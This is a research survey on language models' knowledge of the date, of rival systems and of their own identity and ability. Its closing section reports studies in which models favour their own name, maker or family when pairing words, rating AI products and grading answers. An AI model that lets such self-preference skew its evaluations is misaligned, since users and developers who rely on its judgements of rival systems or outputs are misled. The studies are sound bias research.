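P(past | y) is the combined probability of "was" and "were" after the year y, and the other term is the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will". Across 13 base models, which have only been pretrained, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average. Rewording the sentence made little difference.

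Models learn their implied year from pretraining text. OLMo 2 had two stages of pretraining, and the smaller model's implied year moved from 2021 after the first to 2023 after the second. Counts of how often each verb tense appears with each year in the training text moved in the same direction. Later training as an assistant hardly changed the implied year.

The other measure is the year a model gives when asked for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year, and averaged the answers. Before its training as an assistant, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example instructions and replies, it answered 2023 every time.

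The researchers retrained the model on altered versions of the examples to find what in them caused this. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 to nine of the ten prompts and gave no year for the other. When they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by the same amount, give or take a year. Training on instruction-following examples therefore makes the model's answer consistent, and the years in those examples largely determine which year it gives.

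The two years also depend on different parts of the model's computation. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced a small part of the model's internal representation of one year with the corresponding part for another, the verb tense changed to match. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. Different parts of the network affected it depending on how the question was worded.

They then put the line "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt, using each year from 1900 to 2250. In a small OLMo 2 model they had fine-tuned with a line of this kind, the stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, and the implied year matched 1.7% of the time. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every prompt. Without that fine-tuning, the stated year matched 50.7% of the time and the implied year 1.4%.

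Stronger methods also failed to move the stated and implied years together. Fine-tuning on shifted years brought the implied year to the target in only one of eight attempts. Editing the model's weights directly brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

### What the date experiment means for beliefs about rivals

Suppose the manufacturer in the billing dispute tells Astra that today is December 5, 2026, and Astra repeats the date correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues' evidence suggests that this is a weak test of whether Astra has adjusted anything else, because it could still treat the best systems of April as the best there are.

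The experiment does not show that Astra would do so. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested open models with at most 27 billion parameters and never asked about AI systems. They inferred the year from the models' use of verb tense, a grammatical habit that may be much harder to change than a belief about which company is ahead. When they tried to infer the current year from factual knowledge instead, they got no clear answer. They also measured only the next word, whereas an agent in a dispute can reason about the date before it acts.

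Most of the 351 target years, such as 1931 and 2200, also have little to do with ordinary use, where a customer usually needs to move a model's assumed date forward by a year or so. Of the eight targets that van Adrichem and colleagues report in detail, only 2029 falls in the decade after OLMo 2's data ends, and for that target the implied year matched the prompt. A single success could be luck, but realistic updates may well be easier than the 1.7% figure suggests.

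The results also do not improve steadily with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model matched the implied year for 36.2% of targets, the 9-billion model for 1.1%, and the 27-billion model for 53.3%. The largest Gemma 3 model did worse than one about a seventh of its size. These results show no trend that would predict how Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would behave.

### Six models name the newest systems they know

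Opper, an AI vendor, published a 2026 transcript on its website of a "roundtable" in which six models answered a user's question, then answered again after reading one another's replies. In the first round, the user asked each model to identify its family and name the newest model it knew from that family. In the second, the user asked each model to name the newest model from every participant's family and compare their capabilities.

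This is a single unreplicated session on a vendor's site, and its conditions were unusual. The user said at the start that it was a test of knowledge cutoffs, which encourages a model to consider what it might be missing. The models could also see each other's display names, many of which belonged to systems newer than any described in their training data.

The table shows the answers of the five models included in both rounds. The cutoffs for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 come from Jozefiak. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 named other companies' models in the first round because they misidentified themselves as those companies' products.

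| Model | Stated cutoff | Newest model named, round one | Response to unfamiliar names, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | GPT-4o | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, which Grok 4.6 had named |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Concluded that every family had released newer models |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Concluded the same and estimated how far behind it was |
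| Grok 4.6 | February 1, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Treated the names as labels used only in the session |
| GLM-5.3 | not found | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Doubted that some of the newer models existed |

GPT-5.6 Sol's first answer, GPT-4o, was out of date even by its own training data. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, 21 months before Sol's cutoff, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in between. Sol may have chosen GPT-4o because so much text was written about it during its long time as a leading model. After reading Grok 4.6's reply, Sol changed its answer to GPT-5.2 and judged GPT-4o to be well behind. It still called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the most recent models identified, although it could see that the participants in the discussion included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

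Claude Opus 5 also knew less about recent systems than its stated cutoff suggests. The newest Claude model it could name was Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and it did not recognise GPT-5.2. Anthropic was offering Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by May 9, 2026, according to a system prompt that a Claude model described to the blogger sphelps in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*. All three came out before or during the month in which Opus 5's training data ends. In this session, its knowledge of AI systems stopped about six months before its training cutoff, although a longer conversation might have brought out more.

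### Inference from version labels

Opus 5 compensated for these gaps by reasoning from the other participants' names. The newest models it knew from their families were GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. The participants were called GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so each company had apparently released at least one later version. Opus 5 recalled that half a generation had often added 5 to 15 points on software engineering tests. It concluded that its reference point, Claude Opus 4.5, was probably one to several steps behind the frontier.

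The conclusion was correct, since Anthropic's list of models includes Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. The reasoning required no knowledge of the newer systems beyond their names. But Opus 5 applied it unevenly. It described the names as "evidence against me being at the frontier" even though its own name was just as new. A model that updates its estimate of its rivals but not of itself will overestimate their strength relative to its own.

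In May 2026, sphelps got a similar inference from Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt asked the model what it could infer about the world after its training, and the system prompt gave the date, the model's name and a cutoff of January 2026. The model was most confident that Opus 4.7 had come into existence since its training, because its training data contained nothing about such a model. It was less sure of the date, which it thought a tester might have invented. sphelps published only one session for each set-up, and the transcript shows only that a model can make this inference when asked. An agent occupied with a negotiation might not make it unprompted.

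Version labels are also a crude measure because they order models within one family but give no scale for comparing families. The numbers in "Claude Opus 5.5" and "GPT-6 Astra" do not show which model is stronger. New tier names are even less informative. Opus 5 had never read about a Claude model called Fable, and it could not infer from the name that Anthropic recommends Fable over Opus for the most demanding work. A model can infer from labels that the frontier has advanced without knowing how far, which is consistent with the drop in ordering accuracy for systems released after the cutoff.

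### Not knowing a newer system and assuming that none exists

A model's training data contains nothing about systems released after the data ends, and the model can mistakenly treat this gap as evidence that no such systems exist. Pęzik and colleagues describe the same type of error in response to a question about when the boxer George Foreman died. Foreman died in March 2025, but a model whose data ends earlier might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025" because it has no record of his death.

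Models differ in how often they admit such gaps. After the last drop in each model's score, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, Grok-4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters 13%. These figures probably overstate how often the models would admit ignorance about the newest AI systems. The instructions offered "I don't know" as an answer, and a model can infer from a question about a particular event on a particular date that something happened. The question "Which AI system is the strongest?" contains no such clue, so a model can answer it from memory without noticing that time has passed.

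In the roundtable, a model's willingness to believe in newer systems mattered more than how many it could name. Grok 4.6 knew of GPT-5.2 and Opus 5 did not, but Grok 4.6 dismissed the newer labels and kept comparing the best systems it remembered as if they were current. Opus 5 had a more accurate picture of the frontier despite knowing less about OpenAI's models.

A model that knows today's date can reach the same conclusion without knowing the names of any newer systems. Since no recent model has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months, a model whose training data is sixteen months old should expect the leader to have changed about five times. This only works if the model uses the date in its reasoning, and repeating the date correctly is poor evidence that it does.

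An experimenter could test for a stale frontier belief by asking a model to name the strongest AI system, then asking how likely it is that a stronger one now exists, with and without the date in the prompt. If the model names the wrong system, a low probability on the second question means it has a stale frontier belief, while a high probability means only ordinary ignorance. An agent with a stale frontier belief has no reason to suspect that an unfamiliar opponent is stronger than the best system it remembers.

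## What a model knows about its own identity and ability

When a model estimates the strength gap between itself and a rival, a ten-point error about its own strength matters as much as a ten-point error about the rival's. A model may not know itself better than it knows other systems, because its training data ends before the model exists. That data describes its predecessors and cannot include its own test scores.

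Developers usually tell a model its name in the system prompt, at least in their own chat products. A company that builds an agent on the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave the name out or give a false one. A correct name helps, but it isn't enough for the model to estimate its own ability. If the manufacturer in the billing dispute tells Astra that it is GPT-6 Astra, Astra still hasn't learned any test results for a model of that name.

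### Knowing the family but not the tier or version

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to guess which AI model they were. Variengien sent the question without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Each model could give several guesses with a probability for each, and the probabilities did not have to add up to one. Variengien labels the findings "Quick experimental results", so they should be treated as preliminary.

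The models could identify their family but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). Claude models called themselves Claude, and OpenAI's models called themselves ChatGPT.

A model's family name is weak evidence of its strength. The Claude family includes Fable 5.2 as well as the small Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's underlying model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during pre-release tests, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step.

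Yet when Variengien asked the models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar numbers. Fable 5.2 is one of the top two models on that index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, so the two estimates can't both be close to the truth. Variengien found that recent models underestimate their own scores.

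If a strong model and a weak one give themselves the same low score, the strong one makes the larger error. Suppose a developer's largest model has a true ECI of 165 and its smallest has 150, but each estimates its own at 145. Their errors are −20 and −5. If the two meet in a dispute and each has looked up the other's true score, the large model calculates a gap of −5 (145 − 150) and concludes that it is weaker, although it is 15 points ahead.

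### Searching the web and self-testing

Variengien then gave the models free web access and let them run code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models that found their training cutoff and reasoned that they must be a model released after it.

A model can infer only its earliest possible release date from its training cutoff. That date can show that the model is recent, but not whether it is large or small, because developers often release several tiers with similar cutoffs. A web search can find Epoch AI's full table of scores, but a model needs its own name to find its row.

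A model could estimate its ability without relying on its name by answering a few dozen benchmark questions, marking its answers and comparing the result with published scores. To learn much, it would need questions that strong models get right and weak ones get wrong. Solving problems that every recent model can solve should hardly change its estimate, so some of the failure may be due to the tests the models chose.

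Variengien finds the result surprising because the latest models have made millions of attempts at very hard tasks during reinforcement learning, yet seem to have retained no knowledge of their own ability from them. In this part of post-training, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Variengien suggests that the models' picture of themselves comes mostly from what people wrote about earlier leading models. This would explain why Fable and Haiku gave such similar answers, since both were probably trained on much the same text about older Claude models.

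### Identity confusion since 2024

Older models sometimes got even their own model family wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) calls this identity confusion and divides it into six types.

| Type | What the model gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Its name or version | OpenAI's GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 |
| Reference | Links and documents for its own service | iFlytek's Spark gave a link to OpenAI's developer site |
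| Capabilities | What it can do | A general text model claims that it can diagnose illnesses |
| Profile | Its purpose, design or background | A model describes itself as built for work it is bad at |
| Relationship | Its ties to a company | Google's Bard called itself a Baidu product |
| Creation | Who made it | Google's Gemini-Pro named Baidu as its creator |

The examples for capabilities and profile are hypothetical, and the others come from reports about real models. In their own tests, Li and colleagues found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. The confused models wrote differently from the models they claimed to be, so they ruled out copying and attributed the confusion to hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. Their comparison is good evidence that the confused models were not other companies' products under new names, but weaker evidence against a subtler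 kind of copying, in which a developer trains its own model partly on another model's text.

A larger survey from 2026, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, tested 102 models with 56 requests each, in English and Chinese and with no system prompt. Thirty-eight of them named a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the mistake only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. The survey suggests two causes. Early training data contained so much text about ChatGPT that almost any assistant would identify with it, and a model trained on another model's output may pick up that model's identity along with its skills.

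The other 64 models kept to their official names, but the survey did not test whether they knew their versions. Its software searched for names such as "Claude" and "Gemini", so a Claude model could have claimed to be a version from two years earlier without being counted as confused.

A model that gets its family wrong may overrate or underrate itself, depending on which family it thinks it belongs to. GLM-5.3, for example, took itself for a Claude model in the roundtable. A model that knows its family but guesses its version from memory will usually guess too old a version, and so underrate itself, because its training data describes only older ones. In 2024, for example, GPT-4 called itself GPT-3.

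Models also cannot reliably recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own text from that of other models, and the models rarely did better than chance. Some earlier experiments found above-chance recognition, so the question is still disputed.

### What dates and names reveal about training

Mistakes about dates and identity can also be evidence of how a developer trained a model. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) is based on this idea. According to Shankar, a company spends months pretraining a base model and then builds several releases on it. It often also distils one finished model into smaller ones, by training them to imitate it, and sells the results as different tiers. Models made this way share much of their training text, and nothing in that text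 could identify one as the large version and another as the small one.

Shankar tested which models share a base by giving them multiple-choice quizzes about events on particular days and looking for the date at which their errors rose. For all the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward, that date was around late December 2025, so Shankar suspects that they come from a single pretraining run. They include Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic gives its training cutoff as May 2026. Opus 5 showed the same limit when Shankar asked about software package versions.

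If Shankar is right, the newest Claude model that Opus 5's training data could have contained much text about was Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Opus 5 named that model in the roundtable. But the evidence is indirect, because two separate pretraining runs on the same text would also produce matching cutoffs. Shankar calls everything in the post an estimate.

Shankar also asked models for today's date. Their answers roughly followed the dates when their knowledge of events ended, as one would expect if models answer as though little time has passed since their training. Shankar had to leave out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software uses its models, adds the real date to every request. A model tested without a system prompt may therefore still receive hidden information. The OpenAI models in Variengien's experiment may have received the date,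 yet they still didn't correctly identify their version.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model wouldn't need to know its name if it had some direct sense of its own abilities. People often know they are bad at chess without ever seeing a rating.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models have this kind of self-knowledge. They gave nine models from six developers a set of behavioural tests and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. In one test, a model answered exam questions, and a simulated user then objected to its correct answers. They measured how often the model gave in on each exam subject, then asked it to predict those rates. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

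For comparison, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the questions helped. Asking the model about itself worked about as well as asking the general question. The difference between their correlations, 0.24 and 0.28, is within the margin of error. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better than either, with a correlation of 0.35. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, the predictions fitted the model that made them only slightly better (0.27) than they fitted the others (0.25).

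Even when given its own past results on related conditions, a model predicted its remaining results less well than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same data, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.28. The larger and newer models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small one.

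Most of these tests concern conduct, such as lying under pressure or breaking a company's rules. One measured capability by asking which exam subjects a model does well in. Models tend to find the same subjects hard. Other models' average scores predicted a model's own scores with a correlation of 0.83, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. The test found no self-knowledge, but this is weak evidence that models lack it, because there was so little for a model to know about itself in particular.

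Correlation, like ordering accuracy, ignores the overall level of the predictions, but Blandfort and Pawar report a separate result on that level. In the capability test, models predicted higher scores for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for those agents. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, a model could underrate itself on the ECI and still rate itself above the average agent it meets.

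### Predicting one's own mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, looked for self-knowledge by training models to predict which exam questions a model would get right. Llama3-70B, trained to predict its own results from the questions alone, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model of similar size, reached 78.2% after the same kind of training.

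When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. A record of past results helped most. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on the successes and failures of eight models, predicted Llama3-70B's results more accurately than Llama's own confidence did.

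Other researchers have found signs of self-knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can use what they know about their own states, rather than asking them to describe themselves. Leading models released since early 2024 showed a growing ability to judge whether they would answer a question correctly and to act on that judgement. They also showed some ability to predict their own answers.

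These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can notice that a question is hard, and decline it, using only what another model could work out by reading the same question. In a separate line of research, experimenters alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of that work in *LLM Introspection*, called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other explanations can account for much of the apparent self-awareness.

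### Pairwise calibration

To compare itself with a rival, a model needs to predict where their abilities differ, and predicting which questions are hard for everyone doesn't help with that. To test this ability, Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then checked whether the more confident of two models also did better.

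They call their measure pairwise calibration. Suppose models A and B each say whether they can answer four questions, then try to answer them.

| Question | A's confidence | B's confidence | A's answer | B's answer | Confidence difference | Performance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | right | wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | no | yes | wrong | right | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | no | wrong | right | +1 | −1 |
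| 4 | yes | yes | right | right | 0 | 0 |

Both differences are A's value minus B's, with "yes" and "right" counted as 1 and "no" and "wrong" as 0. The next step is to compare the questions two at a time. A pair of questions is concordant if A's confidence advantage and A's performance advantage are both larger on the same question, and discordant if they point in opposite directions. Pairwise calibration is then Kendall's τ-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

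τ-b = (concordant − discordant) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂))

Here n is the number of pairs of questions, t₁ the number tied on confidence difference and t₂ the number tied on performance difference. Four questions make six pairs. Three are concordant (1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4), and one is discordant (3 and 4). Questions 1 and 3 are tied on confidence difference, and questions 2 and 3 are tied on performance difference. The result is (3 − 1)/√(5 × 5), or 0.4.

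If A had been right and B wrong on question 3, confidence would have matched performance throughout and the result would have been 1. A result of 0 means knowing which model is more confident does not help predict which will do better.

The real values were close to 0, averaging 0.037 on a test of general knowledge and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even that small signal disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A model that is better overall and also says "yes" more often will get a positive value even if its confidence doesn't reflect its particular strengths. Among models with similar accuracy, Claude's confidence matched Gemini's results about as well as Claude's own.

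The average of 0.072 on another mathematics benchmark, an apparent exception, came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason step by step. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, which is effective but doesn't require self-knowledge. This approach also wouldn't work for an agent that has to decide whether to fight a dispute before the other side has made its case.

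Moran and Whiting also compared each model's confidence with the average confidence of all the models. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, they asked the model about each question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. The average predicted the model's success better than the model's own confidence did in six of the seven combinations, and the two predicted it almost equally well in the other.

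These results are about individual questions, whereas a strength gap depends on overall level. Confidence was a poor guide to overall level too. The models that said "yes" most often were not reliably the most accurate, and a model that was unusually confident on one benchmark tended to be so on others. Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. If two agents compared their stated confidence, they might learn more about how their developers trained them than about which of them was stronger.

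The newest models Moran and Whiting tested include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Each model could answer only "yes" or "no". A more recent model that could give a probability might do better.

### Overconfidence on coding tasks

Variengien found that models underrate themselves, but they often overrate themselves when asked about a particular task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model tested was overconfident, meaning that its average predicted chance was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most were still better than random at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

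More capable models were not generally better calibrated. Overconfidence fell as capability rose only among Claude models, not among GPT or Llama models.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract was for one programming task and paid $1 for success but charged $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

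GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only a little less confident but much more cautious, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose even though it got no better at identifying which tasks it could solve. All the models remained overconfident after nine contracts.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. They accepted bad contracts mainly because they overestimated their chances of success. An agent in a dispute may likewise argue too long because it overestimates its chances of winning.

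On software repairs that required many steps, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

Models can also underestimate their abilities. The forum post *Capability self-knowledge as an alignment property* describes small informal tests in which Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 treated tasks they could do as impossible.

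### Overrating a chance while underrating a level

A model can overestimate its chance of succeeding at a task and still underrate its general ability, because that chance also depends on the task's difficulty. In the formula behind the ECI, a model's score depends on its capability C minus the difficulty D. The table uses invented values, with α set to 1.

| | Capability C | Difficulty D | C − D | Chance of success |
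|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| The model's beliefs | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

This model underestimates its capability by two units, perhaps because it identifies itself as an older version. But it underestimates the difficulty by four units, so it predicts an 88% success rate when the true rate is 50%. Someone who saw only its predictions would wrongly conclude that it overestimates its capability.

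There is some evidence that models misjudge difficulty in this way, which caused many of the largest errors in Park and colleagues' forecasting study. Training may also encourage optimism about particular tasks. Moran and Whiting point out that when a developer rewards only correct answers, a model gets no reward for either admitting uncertainty or being confidently wrong. The model therefore loses nothing by being confident. Such training would make a model more willing to attempt a task without teaching it where it ranks among other systems.

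Some of the apparent conflict may reflect progress. The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and overconfidence was already falling among Claude models. Fable 5.2 may be less overconfident about programming than its predecessors. Researchers could check by asking the same model for its ECI, the difficulty of a set of tasks and its chance of solving each one.

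These errors would affect the billing dispute differently. If Astra only underestimates how hard the case is to argue, the error applies equally to the supplier's agent, and the estimated gap in strength stays the same. If Astra misidentifies itself as an older GPT model, the estimated gap shrinks and it will settle too readily. But this assumes that Astra compares the two sides. An agent that estimates only its own chance of winning may be overconfident about a dispute, as Barkan and colleagues' models were about their contracts. Two such agents could be mutually optimistic even if both underestimate their general ability.

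## Favour for the model's own name, maker and family

A model with a lot of information about itself and a rival can still misjudge the gap between them because of two biases. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own name, maker or output more than quality warrants. Family bias is the same tendency toward other models from the same developer.

Researchers have studied several behaviours under these names, and a model that shows one of them may not show the others.

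| Behaviour | Example from the billing dispute | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Liking a name | Astra links "GPT" with "wonderful" and "Claude" with "terrible" | An association |
| Scoring its own output too high | Astra rates its own letter about the invoice above an equally good one by Claude | A grade for a text |
| Forecasting that its own family will win | Astra gives a GPT model a 70% chance against a Claude model when the true chance is 50% | An estimate of capability |

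Only the forecast can be checked against test results to see whether it is too high or too low. A liking for the name "GPT" would distort Astra's forecast if Astra relied on it when it lacked facts about a rival, as it might with one released after its training cutoff. Overrating its own letters would distort the forecast if Astra judged its chances by comparing the two sides' arguments. Most of the evidence is about names and grades, so its relevance to capability estimates depends on whether models make forecasts in these ways.

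### Pairing names with good and bad words

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tests whether models favour their own names, using 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. In the main task, a model reads a list of good and bad words, such as "love", "smart", "war" and "failure", and writes one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". The score is the share of words that the model pairs in its own favour, by giving itself a good word or its rival a bad one. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

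On the developers' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves over both competitors, with average scores between 0.867 and 0.984. When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the preference disappeared. They suspected that the website's system prompt, which identifies the model as ChatGPT, had caused the difference. They then added one line to the API's system prompt that identified GPT-4o either correctly or as the competitor in the test.

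| Identity in the system prompt | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.513 |
| ChatGPT (true) | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| The competitor (false) | 0.002 | 0.004 |

When GPT-4o was given a competitor's identity, it assigned almost every good word to that competitor. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference also shifted towards its assigned identity, though less completely. Its score against GPT fell from 0.989 under its true name to 0.556, close to no preference, when the prompt called it ChatGPT. Both models also favoured "Kingo", a model Lehr and colleagues invented, when the prompt gave them that name.

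The preference extended to the models' makers. GPT-4o's score for favouring OpenAI over Google was 0.979 when answering as ChatGPT and 0.100 when answering as Gemini. The preference extended less reliably to chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, perhaps because of text about the two men in its training data.

A score of 0.943 shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. The task makes the model choose between two names for every word, so even a slight preference could determine every choice.

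The 16 words in a transcript that Lehr and colleagues published include some about ability, such as "smart", "dumb", "success" and "failure". GPT-4o's average of 0.943 means that it paired fewer than one word in 16 against itself, so it must usually have paired most of the ability words in its own favour too. But linking "smart" with GPT is not a forecast of how many points GPT would score on a test.

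### Priming and role-play

Lehr and colleagues tested two other explanations for these results. One was priming, in which the mere appearance of a name in the prompt brings up good associations. If priming were the cause, "You are not ChatGPT" should have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT". But the negated version often made the model prefer the competitor, which is good evidence against priming.

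The other explanation was that a model told "You are ChatGPT" might be playing the role of a character called ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a role would play an unbiased one if instructed to be neutral and unbiased. When they added that instruction, Gemini's preference did not change, and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly. In another test, which assigned no identity, both models paired good words with pronouns such as "me" and bad words with pronouns such as "them".

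The role-play control is less convincing than the one for priming, because a model could fail to follow the instruction to be neutral and keep playing a loyal ChatGPT. GPT-4o's explanation in the transcript was that it had considered each name's "general perceived brand persona", which reads more like a marketing exercise than a conviction. Whether the bias is role-play or a real preference may matter little to a company that uses the model as an agent, since a model in character could make the same biased decisions.

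The effect of the system prompt matters more in practice, since a manufacturer that includes Astra's name in it may strengthen Astra's preference for OpenAI's models. Leaving the name out might not remove the preference, because Variengien found that the latest models can usually identify their family without being told. GPT-4o, by contrast, seems to have been unsure of its identity through the API, and answered "Claude 2.0" when Lehr and colleagues asked which version of Claude it was.

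### Ratings of AI products

Lehr and colleagues also asked models to evaluate products, which is closer to estimating capability. In one experiment, they posed as a software executive considering a security product built on one model instead of its competitor. In another, they posed as a hospital representative and asked how safe a medical chatbot was. The models answered on seven-point scales. These are GPT-4o's average ratings:

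| Product | GPT-4o's assigned identity | GPT-powered version | Gemini-powered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security software | ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Security software | Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Medical chatbot | ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Medical chatbot | Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

The products did not exist, so nobody knows the right ratings. But GPT-4o reversed its ranking of the same two products when its assigned identity changed, so at least one ranking must be wrong.

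The differences are small, and models did not always prefer the product that matched their identity. Under its true name, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a Claude-powered chatbot as safer than a Gemini-powered one, by 4.10 to 3.96. When the prompt said that it was Claude, the gap widened, with scores of 4.09 and 3.72. The models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests across these experiments and a similar one on job candidates who praised one of the models.

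This is the best evidence that a model's preference for a name can affect its judgement of AI systems. Its main weakness is that the models had almost no other information. A model given a rival's test scores might rely on those and ignore the name.

### When a model prefers its own work because it is better

Developers often use language models, called judges, to grade other models' answers. In *League of LLMs* (2025), three OpenAI judges gave answers from OpenAI models an average of 79.94 points and answers from other models 70.94. For two DeepSeek judges, the gap was 0.85 points. The OpenAI judges may have been biased, or OpenAI's answers may have been better. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that competes with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answer every time.

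Human ratings offer one way to separate bias from quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and trained human raters score the 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then judged the answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted this regression to the scores:

judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ(own) + λ(family) + η + error

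S is the average human score. The constant α is the same for every judge, δ adjusts for how lenient or strict the judge is, β measures how closely the judge follows the human raters, and η adjusts for the quality being rated. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the judge's self-bias. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ is the family bias.

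In their simulated example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. For two answers of quality 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25) and the other 0.40. If the judge's own answer has a quality of only 0.2, it scores 0.41, almost the same as the other model's better answer. Someone who compared only the scores would think the judge impartial, although its bias has not changed.

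| Judges | Self-bias | Family bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | positive | positive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | positive | positive |
| Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet | almost none | positive |
| Llama 3 8B | negative | none |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | small at most | none |

The Mistral models and Llama 3 70B came closest to showing neither bias. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness to the source text, where the human raters saw little difference between models. Self-preference is common, but not an inevitable result of how language models work.

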